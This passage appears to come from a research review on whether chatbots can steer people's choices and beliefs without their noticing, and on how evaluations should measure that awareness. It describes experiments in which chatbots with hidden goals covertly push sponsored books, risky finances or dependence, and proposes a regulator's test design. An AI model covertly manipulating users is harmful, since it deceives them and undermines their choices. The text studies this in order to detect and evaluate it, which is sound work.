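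A single conscious source could explain these results, because a chatbot that argues more gives people more reasons both to change their minds and to suspect it. In the field experiment, sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations that raised the subject, compared with 212 in open ones. The e-book chatbots also tilted their descriptions less when they had to be subtle. They gave rival books flat descriptions 8 percentage points more often than sponsored ones, compared with 42 points in plain persuasion.

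Concealment seems to have reduced influence and noticing by similar proportions, because d' for choices was about twice d' for reports in both arms. The estimate for reports in the concealed arm is very uncertain, so concealment could still have hidden the influence more effectively than this suggests. Velez and colleagues conclude from their results that a company may struggle to make a chatbot persuasive and its influence hard to notice just by changing its instructions. Two conditions can't establish a general trade-off between persuasiveness and concealment, and training a model to persuade might have different effects than instructing it to.

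The labelled e-book arm comes closest to a double dissociation. People in this arm reported bias more often and chose sponsored books less often than those in the plain persuasion arm. But the difference in choices could be due to chance, and the label gave people something new to report. A shopper who read the word "Sponsored" could report bias without noticing anything more about the chatbot's wording.

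Even a clear result in that direction would be hard to interpret, because people who notice an attempt to persuade them may resist it. More conscious information then lowers the influence, and the third step of the argument fails. Any warning that works will raise awareness and reduce influence. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, but conscious resistance is enough to explain it. A person who sees a masked arrow more clearly normally has no such reason to resist its effect.

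The same problem would arise if a researcher compared persuasive tactics. Suppose shoppers bought a promoted novel more often when the chatbot gave dull descriptions of its rivals than when it praised the novel lavishly, and also reported bias less often. Shoppers might have noticed the praise and resisted it. The researcher could check by telling some shoppers exactly how the chatbot was praising the book. If they bought it as often as shoppers who saw the praise without being told, resistance would be a less likely explanation.

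### Telling people not to use what they saw

Researchers can also use an *exclusion task*, in which they tell people not to let something affect their answer, then measure whether it does. Sandberg, Del Pin and colleagues (2014) used words for this in *Evidence of weak conscious experiences in the exclusion task*. A word such as MARKET appeared for up to a fifth of a second between two rows of random letters. Participants then saw its first three letters, MAR, and had to complete them with any word except the one that had just appeared. Someone who saw MARKET clearly could write MARCH instead. If MARKET affected someone who hadn't seen it, the word might come to mind more easily and they might write it.

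When no word had appeared, participants produced the forbidden word by chance 12% of the time. A rate above 12% therefore shows that the hidden word influenced them despite the instruction. To treat this as evidence of unconscious perception, researchers have to assume that people who consciously perceive a word will avoid it, even if it also affects them unconsciously.

Sandberg and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 16 people to rate their experience of the hidden word after each trial. People used the forbidden word more often than chance when they reported no experience of it, and almost as often when they reported a weak glimpse. They avoided it only when they reported an almost clear or clear experience. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that failing to exclude a word doesn't prove that a person was completely unaware of it.

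Fisk and Haase (2015) supported this conclusion in a commentary, citing their own experiment. They showed participants either a word or a meaningless string of letters for 75 milliseconds and asked how sure they were that it was a word. People could distinguish the two fairly well, with a sensitivity of 0.74 on a scale similar to d', yet they failed to exclude words. However, Fisk and Haase found no failures when people were fairly sure there had been no word, whereas Sandberg and colleagues found failures even when people reported no experience at all.

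The objection from weak awareness is sound, but these experiments leave open whether a word's identity, the critical feature in the exclusion task, influenced people unconsciously. Someone who reports a weak glimpse knows that something appeared but not which word it was, and they can't deliberately avoid a word they haven't identified. Recognising that a string of letters is a word doesn't reveal which word it is either. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the glimpses may have had no content, and consider the possibility that people couldn't use them.

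Similarly, a shopper who vaguely feels that a chatbot is pushing a book doesn't know which recommendation to give less weight unless they can tell which book it is.

### Exclusion in a conversation

The labelled e-book arm slightly resembles an exclusion task, because a warning and labels told shoppers which books the chatbot was promoting, but nobody told them to ignore the promotion. A shopper could see the label and still reasonably choose the book because it sounded good. The experiment also had no standard for judging whether a particular shopper had discounted the promotion correctly. Avoiding every sponsored book would have been an overreaction, because those books were on average as good as the rest.

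A true exclusion task would tell shoppers to choose the book they would have picked from neutral descriptions. Suppose 61% of shoppers choose the promoted book without this instruction and 45% with it, while 27% of a separate group choose it after seeing only neutral descriptions. The influence is then 34 points, and the instructed shoppers have removed 16 of them, a little under half. If only 15% of the instructed shoppers had chosen the book, they would have overcorrected.

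The remaining 18 points would show a lack of control, but not necessarily a lack of awareness. People completing MAR can easily think of another word, but a shopper who knows that the chatbot made the other books sound dull has still read those descriptions and may have nothing else to go on. Failing to exclude is therefore even weaker evidence of unawareness in a conversation than in the laboratory. The result could still matter legally, because the EU AI Act's ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

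Merikle and Joordens showed participants the word RED or GREEN before a row of symbols in one of those colours, and asked them to name the symbols' colour. People are normally faster when the word and colour match. But when most of the words named the other colour, participants could learn to expect the mismatch, and eventually responded faster when the two didn't match. This reversal appeared only when the words were fairly visible. When the words were heavily masked, people stayed faster on matching trials.

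A researcher could give shoppers a similar rule by telling them that the book the chatbot favours is usually overpriced. Shoppers who can tell which book it favours should then avoid that book, while those who can't may keep choosing it. This test doesn't require shoppers to work out what they would have wanted without the chatbot. Because it works only if they believe the rule and care about the price, the researcher should first check that they follow the rule when the favoured book is obvious.

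Researchers also need to test an honest chatbot alongside the steered one, to distinguish correct discounting from general distrust. Suppose a warning reduces purchases of the promoted book from 61% to 40%. If it also reduces purchases of a well-chosen book recommended by the honest chatbot, say from 50% to 30%, shoppers have probably just become more suspicious of all advice. If they still buy the honest recommendation as often as before, they are telling good advice from bad.

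### Whether awareness helps people resist

Disclosure that is much more detailed than a label can greatly reduce an AI's influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful objective, such as encouraging someone who asked about money to take large risks. Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also tagged manipulative replies, and users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

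Participants rated a belief related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective among participants without DISARM and 3.3 points, or 78% less, among those with it. Participants with DISARM also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). Their intention to follow the advice fell by about half a standard deviation, less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions did. Smith and colleagues therefore argue that awareness alone should not count as successful protection.

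The group without DISARM gave an average bias rating slightly above the midpoint, so it wasn't oblivious. The study would have needed an unsteered chatbot to show how much of that rating reflected real noticing. The people with DISARM may not have become any better at spotting manipulation themselves, because the interface pointed it out for them. They also knew that the researchers' software had flagged the chatbot as manipulative, so some may have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had changed their minds.

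In DISARM, the chatbot planned which tactic to use before each reply, and the interface based its warnings on that plan, which an ordinary product would not have. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels barely agreed with theirs.

A simple warning can also reduce an AI system's influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot that tried to change their view. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present "information in a biased or selective way". Across both experiments,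 warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This didn't make the warning significantly more effective, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. If knowing the direction of the slant adds nothing, the warning probably works by making people generally wary. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's overall trust in generative AI, but they didn't test whether the warning also made people resist a balanced chatbot.

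People can resist an AI's influence even when it is arguing for an accurate claim. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Some participants first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party, alongside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group but only 0.86 in this group, a 28% smaller drop. This group also wrote more and argued back more.

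The chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone, so the message changed only what people believed about the chatbot. The message made them more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party and less likely to accept a correction. An evaluator who took resistance as a sign that people had detected manipulation would misread this result.

The table compares these effects with that of the e-book labels:

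| Study | What people were told | Outcome | Reduction in the AI's influence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Some books are promoted, and these are the ones | Choice of a sponsored book | 17% (none to 44%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Agreement with a misconception | 28% (16% to 40%) |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade and may be selective | Political views | 48% (37% to 60%) |
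| Smith and colleagues | This reply uses this tactic, for this reason | Belief related to the advice | 78% (about 52% or more) |

Except for the e-book figure, these percentages compare how much people's views changed from before a conversation to after it. The researchers mostly had the chatbot argue against a view the person had just expressed, or chose a topic on which the person had given a low rating. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, so some of the change would have happened without any persuasion. The true percentage reductions may therefore be larger.

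The e-book labels may have partly worked, because the interval allows a reduction of up to 44%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Shoppers in the labelled arm were also as likely to give up their book after the debriefing as those in the other persuasion arms, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels. DISARM addressed this problem by showing people which words were manipulative and why.

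But the general warning that Orchinik and Rand used didn't explain any particular argument either, and it worked. Another possible explanation is that their participants had stated a view just before the conversation and could resist by repeating it, as could participants in the DISARM and ChatGPT experiments. E-book shoppers had made no earlier choice. In the writing experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, where warnings also failed, participants had given their opinions weeks earlier and may not have remembered them clearly. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis, but a researcher could test it by randomly assigning some shoppers to choose a book before they talk to a chatbot with labels.

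## Errors from selecting unaware participants and from small samples

Many researchers use a simpler method than any of these tests. They ask all participants about awareness, drop those who show any, and check for an influence on the rest. In the e-book experiment, a researcher could keep the 77.7% of the persuasion arm who reported no bias and count how many chose a sponsored book. If this group chose sponsored books more often than people in the chat placement arm, the chatbot would seem to have influenced people who noticed nothing.

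Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, found that dozens of studies had drawn conclusions by selecting participants who showed no awareness. The method goes back to Peirce and Jastrow, who separately analyzed the judgments their participants had made with no confidence. Awareness scores contain errors, so a group selected for low scores will include people whose scores understate their awareness, even though everyone in the group failed to show any.

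### People who score zero may still be aware

Suppose a test gives each shopper a d' for telling steered replies from unsteered ones, and the average is 0.5. The test's reliability is 0.4, which means that real differences between shoppers account for only 40% of the variation in scores. The rest is luck. Some shoppers who score zero noticed nothing, but others noticed a little and guessed badly. The best estimate of their true awareness therefore lies between their score and the average:

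expected true d' = average + reliability × (score − average) = 0.5 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.3.

The shoppers who seem to have noticed nothing have, on average, 60% of the typical shopper's awareness. On a new forced-choice test, they would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 64% for the typical shopper. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A more reliable test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a reliability of 0.8, these shoppers' estimated average awareness would be 0.1.

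Shanks demonstrated the effect with data from an earlier experiment by Smyth and Shanks. Forty people searched for a letter T among 11 Ls and pressed a key to show which way it was turned. Some layouts repeated, always with the T in the same place. By the end, people responded about 81 milliseconds faster to these layouts than to new ones, so they had learned something about them. The researchers then replaced the T with another L and asked people which quarter of the screen the T belonged in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

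The 14 people who scored 25% or less on the first half of this test had responded 116 milliseconds faster to the repeated layouts, which looks like unconscious learning. But on the second half, nine of them did better, two did worse, and their average rose by 8 percentage points. Practice probably doesn't explain the rise, because people who scored high on the first half dropped by about as much on the second. The test's reliability was only 0.37.

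Shanks also simulated 200 people, each with an underlying level of knowledge that determined both their gain in speed and their awareness score, with separate random errors added to the two measures. The average gain was 101 milliseconds. Among the simulated people with awareness scores of zero or less, it was still 64 milliseconds, although the simulation contained no unconscious knowledge.

The 14 real people may still have learned without awareness. Regression alone predicts that people with low awareness scores should gain less than average, and these people gained slightly more, though with so few of them the difference could easily be chance. Some groups may also be a mixture of people who clearly noticed and people who noticed nothing. Selection would then pick out many who were truly unaware, but the researcher could know this only if the awareness scores formed two visible clusters.

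Yes-or-no answers have the same problem. Suppose steering influences only the people who notice it. Of 100 shoppers, 50 notice the steering, but 20 of them say they didn't. Of the 50 who don't notice, 45 say so. If steering raises purchases by 40 percentage points among those who notice, the 65 shoppers who said no will include 8 extra buyers. The researcher will find a 12-point effect on "unaware" shoppers, even though all 8 extra buyers noticed the steering.

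Comparing people who said no after a steered chat with people who said no after an unsteered one doesn't solve this, because the two groups may differ in awareness despite giving the same answer. Under the signal detection estimates for the e-book experiment, where d' was 0.48, people who said no in the persuasion arm had 0.30 standard deviations more evidence of steering than those who said no in chat placement. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* describes a similar error in memory research, where researchers compare studied items that people fail to recognise with new items that they correctly reject.

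### Noticing happens after the steering begins

Dropping participants who noticed the steering creates another problem in most chatbot experiments, even if the awareness test is perfect. In an experiment with separate groups, people can notice the steering only in the steered group. Dropping them changes who is left in that group, so random assignment no longer makes the groups alike. The masked-arrow experiment avoids this problem because each viewer sees both matching and conflicting arrows, so dropping a viewer removes the same person from both conditions.

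Suppose half of all shoppers are wary and half are trusting. Trusting shoppers are more likely to buy a certain novel, whichever chatbot they use, and less likely to notice steering. The steering itself has no effect on anyone's purchase. For 100 shoppers with the steered chatbot, the results would be:

| | 50 wary shoppers | 50 trusting shoppers | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the novel | 20% | 60% | 40% |
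| Notice the steering | 25 people | 5 people | 30 people |
| Notice nothing | 25 people | 45 people | 70 people |
| Buy the novel, among those who noticed | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| Buy the novel, among those who noticed nothing | 20% | 60% | 46% |

In the neutral group, 40% buy the novel. A researcher who drops the 30 people who noticed will compare 46% with 40% and wrongly conclude that the chatbot influenced people without their awareness. A researcher who instead compares the people who noticed with those who didn't will find a 19-point gap and wrongly conclude that noticing protects people.

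Applying the same exclusion to the neutral group wouldn't make the groups comparable again, because people who wrongly accuse a neutral chatbot may be quite different from those who notice a steered one. If 10% of wary shoppers and 10% of trusting shoppers accuse the neutral chatbot, dropping them leaves that group's purchase rate at 40%.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. The e-book chatbots chose their own tactics, so the people who noticed may have had the most blatant conversations, which may also have been the most persuasive. Dropping these people would make the influence on the rest look too small. Alternatively, persuasion may make people less willing to call the advice biased, so keeping only those who deny bias would select people the chatbot persuaded.

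The earlier calculation, that persuasion moved at least 12.1 in 100 e-book shoppers who reported no bias, avoids this problem because it uses everyone in both groups. A researcher can also safely divide people by something measured before the conversation, such as trust in AI, because the steering can't have affected it.

### How small studies make people look unaware

A researcher who excludes no participants can still make the mistake of concluding that a whole group was unaware just because it didn't report steering significantly more often than the neutral group did.

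A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose 14.6% of people report bias after a concealed sales pitch, as in the e-book experiment, and 9.6% report it after a neutral chat. With 100 people in each group, the power is about 19%, so roughly four studies in five would find no significant difference. With 400 in each group, it is about 58%. Reaching the usual target of 80% takes about 670 people per group.

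The baseline in the e-book experiment was 10.7%, which makes the difference even harder to detect. If the published rates were correct, a study with 400 people in each group would detect the concealed chatbot's effect on choices about 99% of the time, but its effect on reports only 38% of the time. Most such studies would show that the chatbot influenced people but would find no significant evidence that anyone noticed.

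Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, found this pattern in a review of 73 studies of the same search task with repeated layouts. The studies contained 181 statistical tests of awareness. Awareness was not significant in 78.5% of the tests, but it was significant in the other 21.5%, when only about 5% should have been significant if everyone was guessing. The median number of participants was 16.

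For 96 of the tests, Vadillo and colleagues could calculate how far people's awareness scores exceeded guessing. The average was 0.31 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.37. Even after they removed every test that was significant on its own, the rest averaged 0.16. If the true figure is 0.31, a test with 16 people has a power of about 21%, almost exactly the proportion of significant results they found. A researcher would need 84 people for 80% power. (The 0.31 may be somewhat too high, because researchers often left out the details of non-significant tests.)

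Longer tests were more likely to find awareness, and studies with larger samples seemed to be too. In the experiment by Smyth and Shanks, an awareness score that wasn't significant after 24 trials became significant after 96. A preference among journals for publishing significant results could also explain why there were so many, but then those results should have been more common in small, imprecise studies.

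One objection is that the awareness was too slight to explain the learning effect, which often exceeded one standard deviation. Vadillo and colleagues reply that researchers usually measured learning over more than 500 trials but awareness over a few dozen at most. They simulated people who recognised only two of 12 repeated layouts and guessed at the rest, and found an awareness effect of just 0.44 standard deviations, so slight awareness scores are compatible with conscious learning. However, a group average above chance doesn't show that awareness produced the learning, or that everyone in the group had some awareness.

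Asking several awareness questions can add to the problem. A researcher who keeps trying measures until one gives a non-significant result is more likely to conclude wrongly that participants were unaware, just as trying many tests for an effect makes a false discovery more likely.

### When the exclusion rule decides the result

A large sample doesn't help if the conclusion depends on whom the researcher counts as aware. In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had 12 laboratories repeat an influential 2001 experiment by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio. The 1,478 participants watched a stream of words and pictures and pressed a key whenever a target character appeared. In the stream, one unfamiliar Pokémon always appeared beside pleasant words or pictures, and another beside unpleasant ones. Participants later chose between characters,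 then answered questions about what they had noticed.

Moran and colleagues measured the preference for the "pleasant" character after excluding aware participants under four different rules. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, reanalysed the data and added a fifth, stricter rule:

| Who counted as aware | Excluded as aware | People left | Preference in standard deviations (95% interval) |
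|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who correctly described both pairings in their own words (the original rule) | 7.6% | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Anyone who mentioned any systematic pairing | 30.6% | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Anyone who said yes when asked whether such pairings had occurred | 47.9% | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
| Anyone who said yes and also identified which character was which | 26.9% | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
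| Anyone who met any of these four rules | 54% | 665 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

Moran and colleagues replicated the 2001 result under the original rule but found no significant preference under the other rules. But the results under the first four rules didn't differ significantly from one another, so Moran and colleagues did not conclude that the choice of rule had changed the effect.

Kurdi and colleagues argue that comparing the rules this way is misleading because the groups overlap. The 1,007 people left under the second rule are among the 1,340 left under the original one. The other 333 included people who had described only one pairing or had mixed up the two characters. Including these 333 raises the average preference from 0.05 to 0.12, so their own average must have been about 0.33. Kurdi and colleagues call them partly aware and conclude that they produced the apparent unconscious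 effect.

The strictest rule for excluding aware participants isn't necessarily the best. Kurdi and colleagues consider it acceptable to exclude some unaware people by mistake, provided that enough people remain. This is true only if the people who remain are typical of unaware participants. Someone who had come to like one of the characters without knowing why might infer from that liking that it had appeared with pleasant pictures, and a strict rule would then remove the kind of person the researcher was looking for.

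Rules that depend on judging people's own words can also be inconsistent. The proportion of participants counted as aware under the second rule ranged from 15% at one laboratory to 74% at another. An evaluator who uses such a rule should choose it before seeing the results, and also report the results under the alternative rules.

### Remedies and what they assume

Shanks recommends that researchers who select unaware people use two separate measurements of awareness. They could select people by their scores on the odd-numbered questions, then use the even-numbered ones to estimate how aware those people were. This keeps luck on the odd-numbered questions from distorting the estimate. But a shopper's reluctance to accuse a chatbot would affect both sets of answers, so an aware person could still look unaware on both.

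When there is only one measurement, Shanks suggests checking whether the influence on the selected people is larger than regression to the mean alone would predict. *Progressing, not regressing* objects that this check tests whether awareness and influence have a straight-line relationship, not whether the influence is unconscious. It proposes a different correction, which kept false claims of unconscious influence to 5% in simulations. None of these methods restores the random assignment lost when people notice only in the steered group.

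The equivalence test described earlier is one remedy for small samples, because it puts an upper limit on awareness. Suppose 10% of people report steering in both the steered and neutral groups. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference extends to about 8 points, so the steering might have raised reports from 10% to 18%. With 400 in each, the limit is about 4 points. Both limits apply only to awareness that the question detects.

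A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of unawareness means that the results were ten times as probable if people were unaware as if they were aware. Unlike a non-significant result, it can distinguish evidence of unawareness from a lack of evidence. When Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the 96 awareness tests, most favoured unawareness, but none by a factor of 10 or more.

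The calculation depends on how large the researcher expects any effect to be. For the 665 people left under the strictest rule in the Pokémon experiment, Kurdi and colleagues first used a standard setting that allows for large effects, and the data favoured no preference by a factor of 22.83. A reviewer pointed out that earlier studies had found only small effects. With a setting that expected small effects, the factor fell to 1.64, which is almost no evidence either way. The estimated preference was 0.00 in both analyses. In a chatbot study, a researcher who expects aware users to report steering in large numbers will more easily find evidence that users were unaware.

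Instead of selecting unaware participants, a researcher can fit a line through all participants' awareness and influence scores and use it to estimate the influence at zero awareness. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues proposed this method in 1995, but errors in the awareness scores distort the estimate. Suppose each unit of awareness (d') adds 40 points to purchases and there is no influence without awareness. With an average d' of 0.5, the average influence is 20 points. If the awareness scores have a reliability of 0.4, the fitted slope falls from 40 to 16, and the estimated influence at zero awareness is 12 points (20 − 16 × 0.5) instead of zero.

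*Hierarchical models* can correct for this by estimating people's true awareness and the test's error together. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (Prieto, Montoro and colleagues, 2025) applied a Bayesian hierarchical model and a method based on an extension of signal detection theory to experiments with masked shapes. The two methods' awareness measures were highly correlated, but the methods led to different conclusions about how much people had processed unconsciously. The correction for error also depends on assumptions, including that the line stays straight down to zero. The model also needs several answers from each person to separate luck from real differences, and the e-book shoppers answered the bias question only once.

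Researchers can also test a few people so thoroughly that they don't need to rely on group averages. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2026) did this with six observers and masked arrows. Each observer practised identifying the masked arrow, including on easy trials where it was clearly visible, so a low score was less likely to mean they had misunderstood the task or given up. They then kept returning until the Bayes factors for both the awareness task and the priming task reached 10 in either direction for at least four of the six short delays between arrow and mask. This took at least 3,360 trials per task.

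The arrow's effect on response times was very similar across observers, but their awareness varied widely. One observer could identify the arrow's direction better than chance at every delay, while another was at chance for the four shortest. The group as a whole did better than chance at every delay, so a researcher who looked only at the group average would have missed any observer who was unaware.

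Three of the six observers showed a pattern consistent with unconscious priming. At one or more short delays, they could only guess the arrow's direction, yet it affected their response times. When Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues put the two measures on the same scale, the response times were also more sensitive to the arrow than the observers' answers. This is stronger evidence than most earlier priming experiments provide, but interpreting it as unconscious priming still requires assuming that the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the priming task to what the observers consciously saw.

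Training may have mattered too. In an initial session with little practice, the group performed at chance for the two shortest delays, but in the later sessions it did slightly better than chance at both. Some of that change could be due to the much larger number of trials in the later sessions. Chatbot users might also do better on an awareness test after practising with obvious examples of steering, but their scores would then be weak evidence of what an ordinary shopper notices.

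## How a manipulation evaluation could test for unnoticed influence

Google DeepMind and several academic groups have tested whether chatbots can manipulate people, in experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants. These experiments measure influence far better than they measure participants' awareness of it. Some could have measured both with one more group of participants, or with further analysis of the answers already collected.

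### What current evaluations measure

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that the new threshold covers models that could be misused to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The threshold does not depend on whether users notice the influence, so the company judged Gemini 3 Pro by outcomes. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model was more manipulative than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it did not reach the level that would prompt a closer assessment.

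This is a reasonable way to measure danger, because a model that changes many people's beliefs can do harm even if they all notice its influence. However, it can't show whether they noticed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the human studies behind this testing. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, each considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read six cards of short arguments. One version of the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was told not to deceive anyone. Another also had a hidden goal but was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example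 by donating part of their bonus.

Users also rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them a "balanced and objective perspective". This is the closest the studies came to an awareness question. The table shows those ratings, along with how many of the people who started out on the opposite side changed sides:

| Topic | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides, hidden goal | Changed sides, goal and tactics | Rated balance, hidden goal | Rated balance, goal and tactics |
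|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.56 | 3.47 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 2.48 | 2.64 |

In the investment studies, nearly two thirds of the people who had disagreed with the chatbot came to agree with it, and users on average rated its balance slightly above the midpoint. These ratings don't show whether users noticed the slant, because the researchers steered every chatbot in the studies and so had no ratings of a balanced one for comparison.

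Users rated the health chatbot as the least balanced, but they also found it the least knowledgeable and helpful, and the most repetitive, so they may simply have disliked it. The instruction to use manipulative tactics lowered the balance rating by 0.20 points for policy but raised it by 0.16 for health, which is odd if the rating measures how much people noticed the influence.

The cards were also one-sided, so comparing them with the chatbot shows only what a steered conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the full effect of steering. In the health studies, the cards changed slightly more minds than the chatbot with only a hidden goal, but that chatbot may still have changed many. Akbulut and colleagues ran a neutral chatbot, but only with simulated users.

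Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, came closer to a proper awareness test. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as about loneliness or whether to start investing. Of the six versions of the chatbot, two had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on it, two had a benign hidden goal, and two were neutral. Before learning about the hidden goals, participants rated from 1 to 7 how manipulative the chatbot had been, defined in the question as having "a hidden incentive they were trying to push you towards".

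That question is about intent, and the researchers knew which chatbots had a hidden goal. Ratings of the neutral chatbots could give the false-alarm rate, and ratings of the benign ones could show whether people were reporting steering or just advice they disapproved of. But Shen and colleagues published no results for the rating. They analysed how far people's beliefs moved, and found that a harmful hidden goal doubled the odds of a move towards the harmful belief. Their dataset is public, so if it includes the ratings, someone could analyse them without recruiting new participants. The results should be treated with some caution, because participants had just answered questions about whether the chatbot was pushing them towards a harmful decision.

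Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Its 233 participants rated four options before and after talking to a neutral or a manipulative chatbot. Giving the manipulative chatbot a list of psychological tactics added little to its influence. Participants also rated how helpful, informative and sound the chatbot had been, but none of those ratings measures whether they noticed its influence.

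The e-book and basic-income experiments asked steered and unsteered users the same awareness questions, but neither included a forced choice. The basic-income experiment also had an openly persuasive conversation, and people's ratings of it showed that the questions could detect obvious steering. The closest equivalent in the e-book experiment was the labelled arm, where most people still reported no bias, so low rates of reported bias in that experiment are harder to interpret.

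### A design that measures both

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bookshop's chatbot can steer shoppers without their noticing. The regulator first has to name the critical feature and decide whether to test if shoppers notice slant, intent or effect. A pilot experiment might show that most of the influence comes from describing rival books flatly. The regulator would then test whether shoppers notice that slant, but this would not show whether they guessed that a publisher was paying or realised that their own choice had changed. Slant is the best place to start because a researcher can mark every shopper's answer right or wrong.

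Software then randomly assigns each shopper to one of three chatbots, all built on the same model. It also picks a target at random from five books that suit the shopper equally well, and the chatbot describes all five. The unsteered chatbot isn't told which book is the target and describes them all fairly. The covertly steered chatbot describes the target fairly and the other four without enthusiasm. The openly steered chatbot uses the same tactic so crudely that hardly anyone could miss it, for example by dismissing each of the other books in three or four words.

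The shopper picks a book to keep before answering any questions about the chatbot, since the questions could affect the choice. Immediately afterwards, they answer an open question about what they noticed in the way the chatbot described the books. They then answer yes or no to whether it described some books more flatly than others, and say how confident they are.

Finally, the shopper reads two sets of recommendations side by side, one fair and one steered, and tries to identify which one is steered. Both sets should cover books new to the shopper. Shoppers would recognise a set taken from their own conversation, and might defend it because they liked the book it led them to. The steered set should also contain about as much slanted text as the conversation did, since a shopper who has read six slanted replies has had more chances to notice the steering than one who reads a single paragraph.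 Shoppers who used the openly steered chatbot judge a pair whose steered set uses that chatbot's cruder descriptions.

If shoppers can't pick out the steered text even when they see both versions side by side, they probably didn't notice the slant in the chat. But a correct pick doesn't show that a shopper noticed the slant while choosing a book, because the shopper may have learned what to look for from the earlier questions.

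The analysis includes everyone the software assigned to a chatbot. Dropping the shoppers who noticed the steering would undo the random assignment, and dropping those who quit halfway could do the same if they quit because the steering annoyed them. If some shoppers skip the forced choice, the regulator can count their missing answers as correct, so that the gaps don't make shoppers look less aware than they were.

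### Thresholds and sample size

The regulator should decide before collecting any data what will count as influence, as a lack of detection and as a working test. One reasonable set of rules would be:

1. Steering influences choices if the 95% interval for the increase in people choosing the target book lies entirely above 5 percentage points.
2. Shoppers can barely detect the slant if the upper limit for their forced-choice accuracy is below 55%.
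3. The test works if the lower limit for accuracy in the openly steered group is above 75%.

The second rule determines the size of the study. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d' of about 0.18. Suppose that shoppers can really only guess, and the regulator wants a 90% chance of showing that their accuracy is below 55%, with a 5% risk of reaching that conclusion wrongly if it is actually 55%. The number of independent judgments needed is about

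n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857.

Here 1.645 and 1.282 are the z-scores for a 5% error rate and 90% power, 0.25 is the variance of a single guess, and 0.05 is the gap between 50% and 55%.

With 857 judgments, a score below about 52.2% would show that shoppers' true accuracy is under 55%, and a score above about 52.8% would show that they can do better than guessing. A score in between would show neither.

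The 55% limit is a compromise between strictness and sample size. If some shoppers know the answer and the rest guess, an accuracy of 55% means that one in ten knows. A regulator who finds that too lenient could set the limit at 52%, or one shopper in 25, but the study would then need about 5,350 judgments instead of 857. With 857 judgments, the chance of showing that accuracy is below 55% is 90% if shoppers are only guessing, but about 54% if they detect the slant slightly and their true accuracy is 52%.

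Collecting several judgments from each person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each shopper judges ten pairs and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, those ten judgments provide about as much information as five independent ones. The study would then need about 163 people and 1,630 judgments. Participants would also improve with practice, so their later judgments would be less representative of ordinary shoppers.

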